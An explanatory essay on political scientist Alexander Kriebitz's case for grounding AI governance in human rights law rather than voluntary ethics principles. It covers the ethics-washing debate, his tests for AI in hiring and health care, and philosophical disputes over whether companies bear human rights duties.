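# Alexander Kriebitz's case for human rights law over voluntary AI ethics principles

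## What Kriebitz finds lacking in voluntary AI ethics

Alexander Kriebitz is a political scientist at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU) who works on business ethics, international law and artificial intelligence. He argues that companies that build or use AI should be held to internationally recognised human rights, and since 2024 he has campaigned for a treaty that would oblige states to apply those rights to AI. Companies, governments and research institutes have published dozens of AI ethics statements, most of them since 2016, and his argument is part of a wider scholarly debate about whether these statements change what anyone does.

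Earlier in his career, Kriebitz worked at the Technical University of Munich, first as a research associate at its Chair of Business Ethics and then as a postdoctoral researcher. According to Syndicate's short biography *Alexander Kriebitz*, he also studies the ethics of doing business with authoritarian regimes, especially selling and transferring technology to them. He has since moved to LMU, which he lists as his affiliation in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025), written with Caitlin Corrigan and colleagues.

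### Which norms bind whom

Voluntary AI ethics principles are statements of values for AI, such as fairness or transparency, that an organisation adopts without legal obligation. AI4People, a group of scholars, published a well-known set in 2018. It adopted the four classic principles of medical ethics (do good, do no harm, respect autonomy, act justly) and added explicability, which requires that people can understand how an AI system works and who is accountable for it. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published the Asilomar AI Principles a year earlier. Google and SAP issued their own codes in 2018.

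International human rights law consists of the treaties and customary rules that bind states to respect, protect and fulfil human rights. A government respects a right by not violating it, for example by not torturing people. It protects a right by stopping others, including companies, from violating it, which usually requires legislation. It fulfils a right by making sure people can enjoy it in practice, for instance by running schools. The core texts are the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and two later treaties called the International Covenants, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights.

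The central text for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a business "should avoid infringing on the human rights of others". The Guiding Principles are soft law, a standard that states or international bodies endorse but that is not legally binding.

| Text | Who issued it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Future of Life Institute | No one |
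| AI4People framework (2018) | A group of scholars | No one |
| Company codes (Google, SAP and others) | The company itself | No one; the company can rewrite its code |
| Universal Declaration (1948) | UN General Assembly | No one directly; many of its rules bind states through treaties and custom |
| The two Covenants (1966) | States, by treaty | The states that ratified them |
| UN Guiding Principles (2011) | UN Human Rights Council, by endorsement | No one |

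Nothing in the table binds a company. Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, a white paper they edited, concede that human rights law governs states "rather than directly regulating individuals or organizations". So a company that replaces its ethics code with human rights law does not take on a legal duty by doing so. Human rights law instead gives the government a duty to regulate the company, and gives the company a set of texts that courts and UN committees have been interpreting for decades.

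Even governments are not all bound by both of the main human rights treaties. Of the two leading AI powers, the United States has never ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and China has never ratified the one on civil and political rights. Scholars also dispute whether companies can have human rights duties of their own, and much of Kriebitz's case depends on the answer.

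### The ethics-washing critique

In the two years before Kriebitz published his first major paper on AI and human rights in February 2020, critics of AI ethics had accused companies and governments of ethics-washing, or using ethical commitments to look responsible or head off regulation without changing their conduct. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) criticized companies and governments for treating ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. He thought this risked limiting fundamental rights and also undervalued ethics.

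The most famous version of this criticism came from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's 52 members worked for nine months on the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. When the Commission presented the guidelines in April 2019, Metzinger published a commentary headed "Ethics washing made in Europe". In the extract published as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" and the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", since only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also calls the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

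AI Myths' *Ethics guidelines will save us* suggests how a list of values could keep regulators away. A government can leave a technology unregulated, require adjustments that barely affect profits, or restrict and ban uses. The technology industry tends to support the first two options and oppose the third, and talk of "ethical AI" gives it a respectable way to do so. According to Saslow and Lorenz's *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights* (2019), American and Chinese companies often dominated the ethical debate and promoted ideas of ethical AI that could clash with the values of other countries. Proposals for guidelines often came from technology companies themselves.

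The evidence only partly supports the accusation of bad faith. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Companies and private-sector alliances had issued 23 of them, and government agencies 18. Universities, professional societies and a federation of trade unions had issued others, and they had no obvious regulation to avoid.

The vagueness of voluntary principles is much easier to demonstrate. Jobin and colleagues found no principle that all 84 documents shared. Transparency came closest, appearing in 73, but the issuers disagreed about what an organisation should disclose. Some wanted source code, while others wanted the limitations of the system or the money invested in it. They also disagreed about how to achieve transparency. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly advocated audits, while technical solutions came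 mostly from the private sector. Only 13 documents mentioned dignity, the idea with which the Universal Declaration opens.

The same collection contains the Toronto Declaration, in which the campaign groups Access Now and Amnesty International defend the right to equality in machine learning. The declaration is plainly a human rights text, so the voluntary ethics and human rights camps were never clearly separate.

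The critic on whom Kriebitz would later rely makes an argument that needs no bad faith at all. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, starts from the resemblance between AI principles and those of medical ethics, and asks whether principles can work in AI development as they do in medicine. He doubts it, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has:

- common aims and fiduciary duties, such as a doctor's duty to put the patient's interests first
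- a professional history with settled norms
- proven methods for translating principles into practice
- robust legal and professional mechanisms of accountability

An engineer who disregards a company's statement on fairness can usually be penalised only by the company, whereas a doctor who disregards the profession's principles can lose the right to practise. Mittelstadt warns that agreement on high-level principles can hide deep political and normative disagreement. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, describes a large gap between principles and practice, which widens when people interpret the principles differently. But it also defends the principles on the grounds that people designing AI systems together would find the work harder without a common framework.

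Some critics of voluntary AI ethics had already recommended human rights as the remedy before Kriebitz did. Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019), in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, promised "An End to Ethics Washing" in their subtitle. In *Laying down the law on AI*, Access Now, which had a staff member on the EU expert group, supported the group's guidelines but insisted that a voluntary framework could only be a first step. OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize "ethics" over human rights?* suggests that the debate had focused on ethics because Europe, the United States and China were competing over AI and none of them wanted to constrain its own innovators. Kriebitz's complaint about voluntary ethics was thus not new. The tests for AI systems that he derives from human rights are more distinctive.

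### From business ethics to a treaty

Kriebitz and Lütge (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, ask what human rights obligations imply for companies that develop and use AI. Christoph Lütge held the chair at which Kriebitz worked. The two start from companies' growing human rights obligations, discuss whether AI inherently conflicts with human rights and human autonomy, and end with what it means to conform to human rights in problem areas specific to AI. They draw quite freely on AI ethics. One part of the paper asks how AI might serve beneficence, the principle of doing good, in areas that matter for human rights. They also cite AI4People repeatedly, which is unsurprising because Lütge was one of its authors.

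Lütge disclosed in a note to the paper that he had received project funding from Facebook, Fujitsu and Huawei for research on AI and ethics, as a TUM professor and as director of the university's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. Kriebitz declared no conflict of interest. Facebook announced in January 2019 that it would support the new institute with $7.5 million over five years. A technology company paying for research on the ethics of technology is close to what critics of ethics-washing had in mind, and Kriebitz was Lütge's junior colleague.

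His later writing, however, shows little deference to the sponsors. In *Protecting and Realizing Human Rights in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a brief the institute published, Kriebitz treats the use of face recognition to identify Uyghurs in China as a human rights violation. He cites a Washington Post article reporting that Huawei had tested software that could recognise Uyghurs and alert the police. A citation is easy to include, so it is weak evidence of independence, and it cannot settle whether the funding affected which questions the institute took up.

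The brief also contains Kriebitz's most direct criticism of AI ethics, which is fairly mild. Drawing on Mittelstadt, he writes that AI ethics has been harder to implement because of its "perceived vagueness" and because non-binding standards are difficult to enforce. He presents human rights as "a further avenue to hold companies accountable", which would add to the ethical discourse rather than replace it.

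Vagueness is the weaker of the two complaints, because human rights are vague too. Kriebitz calls them a "comprehensive - and sometimes ambiguous - normative concept" and admits that nobody can always tell in advance whether an action raises a human rights issue. Human rights are clearer than ethics principles only where courts have already narrowed their meaning, and courts have had far longer to do that for torture than for opaque algorithms.

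Kriebitz's stronger objection to voluntary AI ethics is that nobody can enforce it, but this is also a problem for the brief itself. Kriebitz connects companies to human rights through the UN Guiding Principles, which bind companies no more than the Asilomar principles do. A second set of unenforceable standards would do little to fix this, so the argument needs binding law.

Another business ethicist, Wörsdörfer (2023), had already reached that point in *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0*. He grants that ethics initiatives can motivate professionals to behave well, but argues that the debate relies too heavily on corporate self-regulation, without adequate monitoring, enforcement or sanctions. He wants binding legislation combined with a stricter competition policy. He also warns of "ethics shopping", in which companies move their work to countries with laxer standards. This matters for Kriebitz's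 next step, because a national law does little about a company that can move its work abroad.

In their February 2025 white paper, Kriebitz and Corrigan call for "a unified and binding international framework". They present a draft of one, the Munich Convention, a proposed treaty on AI, data and human rights. It grew out of a summit in Munich in July 2024 and so far binds no state. The demand for a binding framework is new since 2020, but Kriebitz's opinion of AI ethics seems to have changed much less. The white paper's passage on early ethics frameworks is headed "Laying the Groundwork", and the editors credit the guidelines that embarrassed Metzinger with influencing the EU's AI Act, a binding law. If they are right, the guidelines helped shape regulation, and the strongest form of the ethics-washing charge, that they served to prevent it, fails in this case.

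By 2025 Kriebitz mainly criticizes the state of regulation, which he and Corrigan describe as fragmented, led by Western initiatives and inconsistently enforced. They cite the American government's revocation of its own executive order on AI as a warning against relying on single governments. Kriebitz does not accuse anyone of ethics-washing in the brief or in the white paper's main argument. Others have presented the project in terms closer to the old critique. For example, the Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, a partner in the campaign, describes the convention as a response to, among other things, "the proliferation of voluntary ethical guidelines".

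Kriebitz has not given up on soft law either. As a first step, Kriebitz and Corrigan recommend a non-binding resolution of the UN General Assembly. To show what the UN Human Rights Council can achieve, they cite the Guiding Principles and the Council's 2021 resolution recognising a right to a healthy environment, neither of which is binding. These precedents suggest that soft law can help bring about binding rules, but the same could be said of the ethics guidelines.

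The white paper omits the best evidence for its case. It mentions Google "notably abstaining from military AI projects" as one of the private sector's contributions to AI ethics. But on 4 February 2025, sixteen days before the white paper came out, Google had announced new AI principles. These dropped its pledge not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, which Google was free to do because the pledge was voluntary.

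## How he turns human rights into tests for AI

The human rights treaties of 1966 do not mention AI, so nobody can read rules for it directly off their text. Kriebitz and Lütge therefore begin their 2020 paper with the idea behind the treaties, which they take to be self-determination: people have human rights because each of them should be able to decide how to live. Drawing on Kant and John Stuart Mill, they get three rules from this:

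- Consent: something that would otherwise violate a person's right is acceptable if the person freely agrees to it, as patients do before surgery.
- The harm principle: preventing harm to others is the only good reason for exercising power over people against their will.
- Proportionality: when rights conflict, a restriction of one of them must be no greater than its legitimate aim justifies.

The rules build on each other. If everyone affected by an AI system has freely agreed to its use, their self-determination is intact. If someone has not agreed, whoever uses the system may restrict that person's rights only to prevent harm to others, and only as far as that aim justifies. Kriebitz's 2023 brief gives the example of compulsory vaccination, which involves all three steps. Some people refuse consent, the state wants to prevent a health crisis, and it must weigh the size of that crisis against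 the intrusion on their bodies.

Kriebitz and Corrigan give the legal version of proportionality, which also requires that a law prescribe the restriction. The restriction must be proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as public safety or public health. A company can try to be proportionate, but its terms of service don't meet the added requirement because they are not a law.

Some rights cannot be weighed against other considerations. Torture and slavery remain forbidden even in wars and states of emergency, so an AI tool for torturers fails the test however many lives it might save. In the brief, Kriebitz puts "dehumanizing actions" on the same list, though that category is much vaguer. He describes the racial profiling of Uyghurs as dehumanising, so under his test the Chinese government cannot defend it as a proportionate response to extremism.

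### Why AI as such violates no right

Kriebitz and Lütge next ask whether AI conflicts with human rights inherently or only contingently. An inherent violation, such as slavery, is wrong whatever the circumstances. A contingent violation depends on who uses the technology, how and where. They conclude that AI does not inherently violate any human right.

This is hard to dispute given the three rules, because one harmless use shows that a technology is not wrong in all circumstances, and AI has many such uses. For example, someone who asks a program to translate a letter has consented to its use and normally harms nobody.

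A more serious objection is that AI undermines self-determination by taking decisions away from people. One reply draws on meta-autonomy, the idea from the AI4People framework that a person who freely delegates a decision to a machine is still exercising autonomy. This reply works for the person who delegates, but it is much weaker for the person affected by the decision, who may have had no say in the delegation. For example, a bank's choice to automate its lending does not make its customers more autonomous.

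The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. Databases and surveillance cameras would pass the same test, since both have harmless uses. It rules out a blanket condemnation of AI and leaves the practical work to the contingent violations, of which Kriebitz and Lütge distinguish four:

1. The input violates rights. Police DNA databases are an example. The British one long held the profiles of people whom no court had convicted.
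2. The output causes harm that nobody intended. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages.
3. People use AI in an area that does not suit it, such as judging online speech. Whether a post is illegal hate speech often depends on context that an automatic filter misses.
4. A human rights violator uses the system. Kriebitz and Lütge cite a New York Times report on Chinese police profiling Uyghurs, with 500,000 face scans in one month.

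### Purpose, process and outcome

In the 2023 brief, Kriebitz rearranges this material to follow the life of an AI system, from the first product idea to its effects. He now distinguishes violations by intent, by design and by outcome.

A system violates human rights by intent if its purpose violates them. This includes the violator from the 2020 list, but Kriebitz extends it to ordinary companies. His example is software that searches job applicants' social media profiles to find out whether they belong to a trade union. Such a tool violates labour rights even if it works perfectly, and making it more accurate would make the violation worse. He wants developers to examine a product's purpose when they first conceive it and to consider who might buy it, because the same product may have very different consequences if police in an authoritarian state use it.

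Violations by design concern how a decision is made. The Universal Declaration includes a right to an effective remedy, and a person can hardly contest a decision that nobody can explain. Kriebitz therefore sets strict standards for opaque AI in courts, policing, recruitment, health care and education, and stricter ones where the consequences are irreversible. In those areas he asks for human oversight, explanations and an effective way to correct mistakes, so even a well-meant AI system in a courtroom could fail this test.

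He mistakenly calls opaque systems "non-deterministic" and contrasts them with deterministic ones, whose method he says is clear in advance. But a neural network can be deterministic, giving the same answer to the same input every time, even when its developers cannot explain that answer. The right to a remedy depends on whether someone can explain the decision, so a company that took "non-deterministic" literally would check whether the system's answers vary when it should check whether anyone can explain them.

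Violations by outcome arise when a system's results harm people or disadvantage a group, usually because of the data or the model. They can occur without a bad purpose or an opaque process.

The new scheme is easier to use than the old one because it shows roughly when a company should ask each question. But the brief lacks the 2020 list's separate category for data obtained by violating rights. A developer could train a medical system on records taken without the patients' consent, and the system could still have a good purpose, an explainable process and fair results.

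### AI in hiring

In *Is AI recruiting (un)ethical?* (2022), Kriebitz and Anna Lena Hunkenschroer, who worked at the same chair in Munich, apply the method to recruiting. They discuss tools that write and target job advertisements, screen CVs, analyse video interviews and test skills through games. In 2018, it became public that software Amazon had tested systematically discriminated against women.

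They take the rights at stake in recruitment, ask which features of AI might threaten those rights, and derive five tests. For each test, they conclude that the conflict between AI and human rights is not inherent.

| Test | Right behind it | Main objection | Why they find no inherent conflict | What employers should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Property (the employer's) | AI misses empathy and team fit | It depends on the task | Audit the tools and use them only for what they can measure |
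| Autonomy | Freedom, including choice of occupation | Machines take weighty decisions about people | Recruiters can keep the final say | Have people make the hiring decisions |
| Nondiscrimination | Equality | Biased data can standardise discrimination | The bias comes from people, who can correct it | Audit data and software, and validate tools for disabled applicants |
| Privacy | Human dignity | AI may reveal pregnancy or sexual orientation | The employer decides which data to use | Obtain consent and collect only relevant data |
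| Transparency | "Right to be told the truth" | Nobody can fully explain some decisions | The general mechanism is explainable | Disclose the selection criteria and simplify algorithms if necessary |

The duties in the last column are sensible and fairly demanding. The verdicts are less secure, because several of them depend on a lenient reading of the right. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz admit that AI recruiting may well conflict with autonomy if autonomy means that recruiters control every step. They find no inherent conflict because they require only control over the final decision. They also acknowledge that people who care strongly about privacy might reject any use of biometric data. In their conclusion, they argue openly against the strictest interpretation of human rights, to leave room for new technology. That may be good policy, but it means the rights alone don't determine the verdicts.

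Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz also rely heavily on comparisons with human recruiters, who are biased, cannot always explain their choices and are not necessarily better listeners. These comparisons support the claim that AI could improve hiring on average, and they say they use utilitarian reasoning where it helps. But this is an odd defence in terms of rights, because a woman rejected by a biased program has a complaint even if the recruiter it replaced was worse.

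An employer who took a voluntary fairness principle seriously would also audit its software. Google's 2018 code, for example, committed the company to avoiding unfair bias, particularly over characteristics such as race, gender and disability. The human rights analysis goes further in three ways. It puts the burden on the employer to prove that the system does not discriminate, even when individual decisions are hard to trace. It connects fairness to privacy, since an employer that never learns of a pregnancy cannot hold it against the applicant. It also gives rejected applicants grounds to complain, rather than only a company's promise of fairness.

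But much of this precision comes from ordinary statutes. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz take the right to complain from Germany's General Act on Equal Treatment and the right to an explanation from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They concede that most sources of a right to transparency are not constitutional. Their "right to be told the truth" comes from two scholars writing on the ethics of hiring, and none of the core human rights texts contains it under that name. So in a country without such statutes, the same method would give employers much vaguer instructions, closer to those of an ethics code.

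### A violation by outcome

Kriebitz's main example of a violation by outcome is an American health-care algorithm, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

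The hospital automatically put forward patients whose risk scores were above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of the people above the threshold. That share rose to 46.5% when the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the gap disappeared.

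The algorithm's inputs excluded race, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of costs underestimated how ill they were.

Kriebitz attributes the gap to Black patients' smaller financial means, but this is only part of the explanation. All the patients had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that come with poverty, such as transport and childcare, but also to mistrust of the health system and to doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

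The case shows why a simple rule against bias is hard to write. Obermeyer and colleagues checked the algorithm for calibration, which requires that Black and White patients with the same score have, on average, the same actual result. In symbols, E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White], where R is the score and Y is the result that matters. The algorithm roughly passed when Y was cost but failed badly when Y was health. A company that promises "fairness" without naming a measure could mean calibration or something else. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* lists demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups, and equal opportunity, which requires that the system identify deserving cases equally often in each group.

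Human rights help with part of this problem. The right to health is about people's health, so it gives a reason to measure illness rather than cost, but it does not supply a formula. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz offer one for hiring, under which people with the same properties should have the same chance of a given outcome, though they add that discrimination has dimensions no formula captures. The health-care algorithm would satisfy that formula if the properties were the ones in its input data, because two patients with identical records got identical scores whatever their race. It would fail if the relevant property were how ill the patients were, so someone still has to decide which properties count.

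The study also casts doubt on human oversight, a safeguard on which both the brief and the hiring paper rely. Doctors could see additional information about patients and made the final decisions on enrolment, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

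Changing what the algorithm predicted worked far better. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new version, which predicted a mixture of health and cost, cut that number by 84%, to 7,758. Outside researchers with unusually good access to the data and a manufacturer willing to cooperate achieved this without a human rights claim. Neither is common, and people who use biased medical algorithms often do not know about the bias, according to the systematic review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*. This is a good argument for Kriebitz's view that companies should have to look for such violations themselves.

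### When people cannot refuse

Consent is the weakest of the three rules. Kriebitz and Lütge concede that it means less when a company has far more power than its customer. Someone who must accept a platform's terms to stay in touch with friends has agreed to them, but hardly in the sense that self-determination requires.

Job applicants are in a worse position. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz accept that an applicant may be unable to withhold data without being disadvantaged. They reply that AI did not create this problem, which is true, since applicants could not easily refuse a human recruiter's questions either. But their own examples show that AI makes the problem more serious, because a program can record millions of data points and infer things the applicant never chose to disclose, whereas an interviewer forms an impression. They still ask employers to obtain consent.

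EU law gives consent less weight. Under the preamble of the GDPR, consent should not count as a valid legal basis where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz also demand that employers collect only data relevant to the job, which protects applicants better than consent does because it applies whether or not they have signed anything. This is a proportionality rule, and the employer has to judge what is relevant. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz admit that the line between relevant and irrelevant data can blur.

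By 2025 Kriebitz no longer relies on consent alone. He and Corrigan want people to have legal rights to opt out, have their data forgotten, receive explanations and obtain remedies. Explanations and remedies help even those who had no real choice at the start. Opting out is less reliable because of the same imbalance of power. A job applicant who opts out of the algorithm benefits only if a person reads the application with equal care, and an employer with thousands of applications has little reason to guarantee that unless the law requires it.

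## Whether companies can bear and interpret human rights duties

Kriebitz's tests depend on two assumptions, that companies have human rights duties and that they can work out what these duties require. No other business ethicist seems to have published a direct reply to him, but lawyers and philosophers dispute both assumptions. Critics also argue that human rights leave out important harms and impose a Western standard.

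### Do companies have human rights duties?

Companies have hardly any human rights duties under current law. Lane (2022), in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, finds no binding obligations on businesses in international human rights law. When a government fails to protect someone from a company, a court can hold the government responsible, but such judgments give companies little guidance because they very rarely specify what the company should have done. Lane finds the UN Guiding Principles more helpful, but John Ruggie wrote them for every industry, and they offer AI developers limited guidance.

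Kriebitz relies on the Guiding Principles to make companies accountable. By the end of his 2023 brief, he describes companies as accountable for both the "realization and protection" of human rights, where realization includes entitlements such as health and education. He doesn't argue for this larger claim, which goes well beyond the Guiding Principles, which give companies a responsibility to respect rights and leave protection to states.

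Nien-hê Hsieh, a business ethicist at Harvard, rejects even the smaller duty. *Should Business Have Human Rights Obligations?* (Hsieh 2015) treats everyone's status as an equal member of society as central to human rights. Guaranteeing that status is naturally the state's job, because the state has authority over everyone in its territory. A company has no such authority. It chooses its staff and customers, and it may put their interests ahead of other people's.

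Denis Arnold argues that companies do have human rights duties, for two reasons. First, human rights protect what people need to act as agents at all, such as liberty, physical security and subsistence, and companies must respect these basic rights whatever the law says. Second, there is a kind of social contract. Arnold (2016) points out in *Corporations & human rights obligations* that mainstream business organisations, individual companies and most governments have endorsed the expectation that companies respect human rights. He adds that if only states had to respect people's equal status, firms would be free to discriminate by race, sex or caste. He also denies that anyone is asking companies to behave like states, since the Guiding Principles set much lower expectations for them.

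Hsieh still thinks companies have responsibilities in relation to human rights, and Hsieh's account leaves room for making some of those responsibilities legally binding. Hsieh and Arnold therefore often agree about what a company should do but disagree about why. Both could condemn the seller of a health-care algorithm that underestimates how ill Black patients are. Hsieh could say that the company has harmed people and that the state has failed to protect their rights, while Arnold could say that the company itself has failed to respect those rights.

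Arnold is more convincing on the duty to respect rights, because a company can refrain from discriminating without acting like a government. But his defence covers fewer rights than Kriebitz needs, since a rejected job applicant's claim to an explanation is not obviously a matter of liberty, physical security or subsistence. The social contract argument covers more rights, because Ruggie insisted that the Guiding Principles include all human rights, but it depends on endorsements of a non-binding text. A company that has endorsed the Guiding Principles can change its mind, as Google did about AI for weapons.

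Florian Wettstein, a business ethicist at the University of St. Gallen, thinks the Guiding Principles require too little of companies. His *Normativity, Ethics, and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2015) credits Ruggie with shifting the burden of proof to those who deny that companies have human rights responsibilities, but criticises him for interpreting these responsibilities very narrowly. Wettstein's earlier *Silence as Complicity* (2012) argues that a company working under an abusive government can become complicit by staying silent, and so may have a moral duty to put pressure on that government. A company selling face recognition in Xinjiang might then have to do this as well as check its own product.

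### Two meanings of "human rights"

Much of this dispute depends on what human rights are. Hsieh (2017), in *Business Responsibilities for Human Rights*, distinguishes two approaches. The moral approach treats human rights as basic rights people have before any law exists. The institutional approach starts with the rights listed in the Universal Declaration and later documents, and assigns the duties mainly to states. Hsieh prefers the institutional approach and thinks the choice matters more than most scholars realise.

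Kriebitz treats human rights as both moral and legal claims. He and Lütge derive their three rules from self-determination through moral reasoning, which can apply to anyone. But his use of human rights as a remedy for weak AI ethics depends on treaties and courts.

Kriebitz can't simply take companies' duties from the moral view of human rights and enforcement from the legal view. If human rights are moral claims, companies can have duties under them, but these duties are no easier to enforce than an ethical principle. Courts can enforce human rights if they are a legal institution, but mostly against states.

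Legislation is the best way to resolve this dispute, because a state can give companies duties under its own law whatever philosophers conclude about where these duties come from. In a 2020 comment on science, which Lane cites, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights called on states to create a legal framework requiring non-state actors to carry out human rights due diligence, the continuing work of finding, preventing and accounting for their harms to human rights. Both Hsieh and Arnold could accept such a law. Kriebitz's later demand for a treaty therefore has a firmer basis than his claim that companies are already accountable.

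### Are human rights any clearer than ethics?

A company that accepts human rights duties still has to interpret them. Kriebitz concedes in the brief that interpretation is "traditionally the domain of courts and governmental bodies" and hard for companies, especially when rights conflict. For instance, redistributing income can support the right to a decent standard of living but limit the right to property. Courts or public authorities normally decide how much weight each right gets, and he thinks cultural and contextual differences matter in those decisions.

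Kriebitz's answer is to check an AI system's purpose, process and outcome in turn. This helps a company notice a conflict of rights but gives it no method for resolving one.

A better reply is that human rights already have a body of interpretation. Chatham House, a British think tank, says they have "clarity and specificity" and mechanisms for oversight and accountability. Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, argues that human rights law can supply authoritative definitions of contested terms such as fairness and equality. Lane similarly argues that it offers guidance on balancing competing rights and interests.

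Courts have already used that guidance on AI. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that a law behind SyRI, a Dutch government system that profiled people to detect welfare fraud, violated the right to privacy. The court applied the kind of proportionality test Kriebitz has in mind and found that the law did not fairly balance fighting fraud against protecting private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The same year, the Court of Appeal in London ruled against the way South Wales Police had used live face recognition.

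But the defendant in both cases was a public body, and both cases turned largely on privacy. Lane, writing in 2022, found no international judicial decisions on AI and human rights, and considerable uncertainty about how rights other than privacy and data protection apply to AI. Human rights law tends to develop in response to alleged violations, so guidance often comes too late to help the first company that faces a problem. Developers of machine-learning systems also may not foresee what the systems will do or how customers will use them. Several companies in different countries may have contributed to a single system, and it is often unclear which is responsible for what.

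Scholars who apply human rights to AI also disagree about the results. *Do human rights frameworks identify AI's problems?* compares their frameworks and finds that they identify AI's implications differently. Risse, a political philosopher at Harvard, warns against treating human rights as an "escape hatch" from philosophical disagreement about AI. People who think they have avoided philosophy may have assumed an answer without acknowledging it, as in Kriebitz's lenient reading of autonomy in recruiting.

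Voluntary principles may help companies interpret their human rights duties. Lane examined 99 AI governance initiatives, ranging from legislation to companies' own codes, and found that many of them clarify how human rights apply to AI. They partly make up for gaps in human rights law, although there are so many that a company may not know which to follow. Lane still prefers human rights to ethics as a foundation, because states have agreed on human rights and because they emphasize accountability and remedies. This supports Kriebitz's view that human rights and ethics are complementary, but not the idea that human rights are precise and ethics vague.

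### The self-driving car

Kriebitz and Lütge's 2020 paper includes an example in which human rights duties are particularly hard to interpret. A manufacturer has to decide in advance how a self-driving car should behave when it is about to crash and every option would hurt someone. Everyone at risk has the same right to life, so that right alone does not settle whom to save. Nobody has consented to being hit, and the harm principle doesn't help much when harm is unavoidable.

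They turn to the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls. People choose rules for their society without knowing who they will be in it, so nobody can favour their own position. Here, the people choosing do not know whether they will be in the car or on the pavement.

A rule that minimises deaths looks better from behind the veil than one that always saves the passengers, however much the passenger rule appeals to buyers. Suppose the car can hit either five people or one, and you are equally likely to be any of the six. Your chance of dying is 5/6 if it hits the five and 1/6 if it hits the one.

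But human rights may not permit this calculation. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground. The court held that sacrificing innocent passengers violated their dignity, even though they would probably have died anyway. A rule of saving the young first raises another problem. People behind the veil might agree to it, since everyone is young before they are old, but it looks like plain age discrimination.

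A German government commission on automated driving, which included Lütge, had proposed rules for such cases in 2017. Cars should put people before property and animals, and must not select victims by age, sex or physical or mental condition. Programming that generally reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable, but the rules forbid offsetting one victim against another. These last two rules are hard to reconcile when a crash is imminent, and the commission doubted that anyone could standardise decisions in true dilemmas.

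Kriebitz and Lütge conclude that companies must defer to the law and to democratic decisions here. This is sensible, since a carmaker has no mandate to decide which strangers should die. It also means the company interprets the right only in part. Its human rights analysis can rule out some options, such as selecting victims by sex, but a legislature has to choose among the rest.

Deferring to national law works where the legislature has passed a suitable law. Germany, for example, passed a law on autonomous driving in 2021 that gives human life the highest priority and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics. Where there is no such law, a company has nothing to defer to. Where the government violates human rights, deference would be wrong, and Kriebitz clearly does not want companies to follow Chinese law on the profiling of Uyghurs. So a company still has to judge which laws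 it should obey. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should seek ways to honour human rights when national law conflicts with them, but this leaves most of that judgment to the company.

### What individual rights leave out

Human rights might also fail to cover everything that matters, even if they are clear enough. An AI system can do damage without violating any identifiable person's rights. If a recommendation algorithm makes public debate slightly angrier and less truthful, each user loses very little and would struggle to show a violation, even though the harm to society may be great. AI could also make the rich much richer while everyone else keeps a decent standard of living. Critics such as the historian Samuel Moyn object that human rights do little to address this kind of inequality.

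Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, accept much of this but answer that human rights cover a set of especially important claims, so respecting them is "necessary but not sufficient" for ethical AI. They give the same answer to the complaint that human rights neglect animals and the rest of nature. Kriebitz can easily accept this answer, but it limits what he can promise, because a company could pass every human rights test and still leave society worse off.

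Smuha (2021) goes further in *Beyond a Human Rights–Based Approach to AI Governance*, rejecting the charges that human rights are too individualistic, too narrow or too abstract. But Smuha thinks a human rights approach risks failing without concrete legal rules, better enforcement and a society whose institutions make rights possible. The last condition matters for the recommendation algorithm because courts, elections and a free press depend on functioning public debate.

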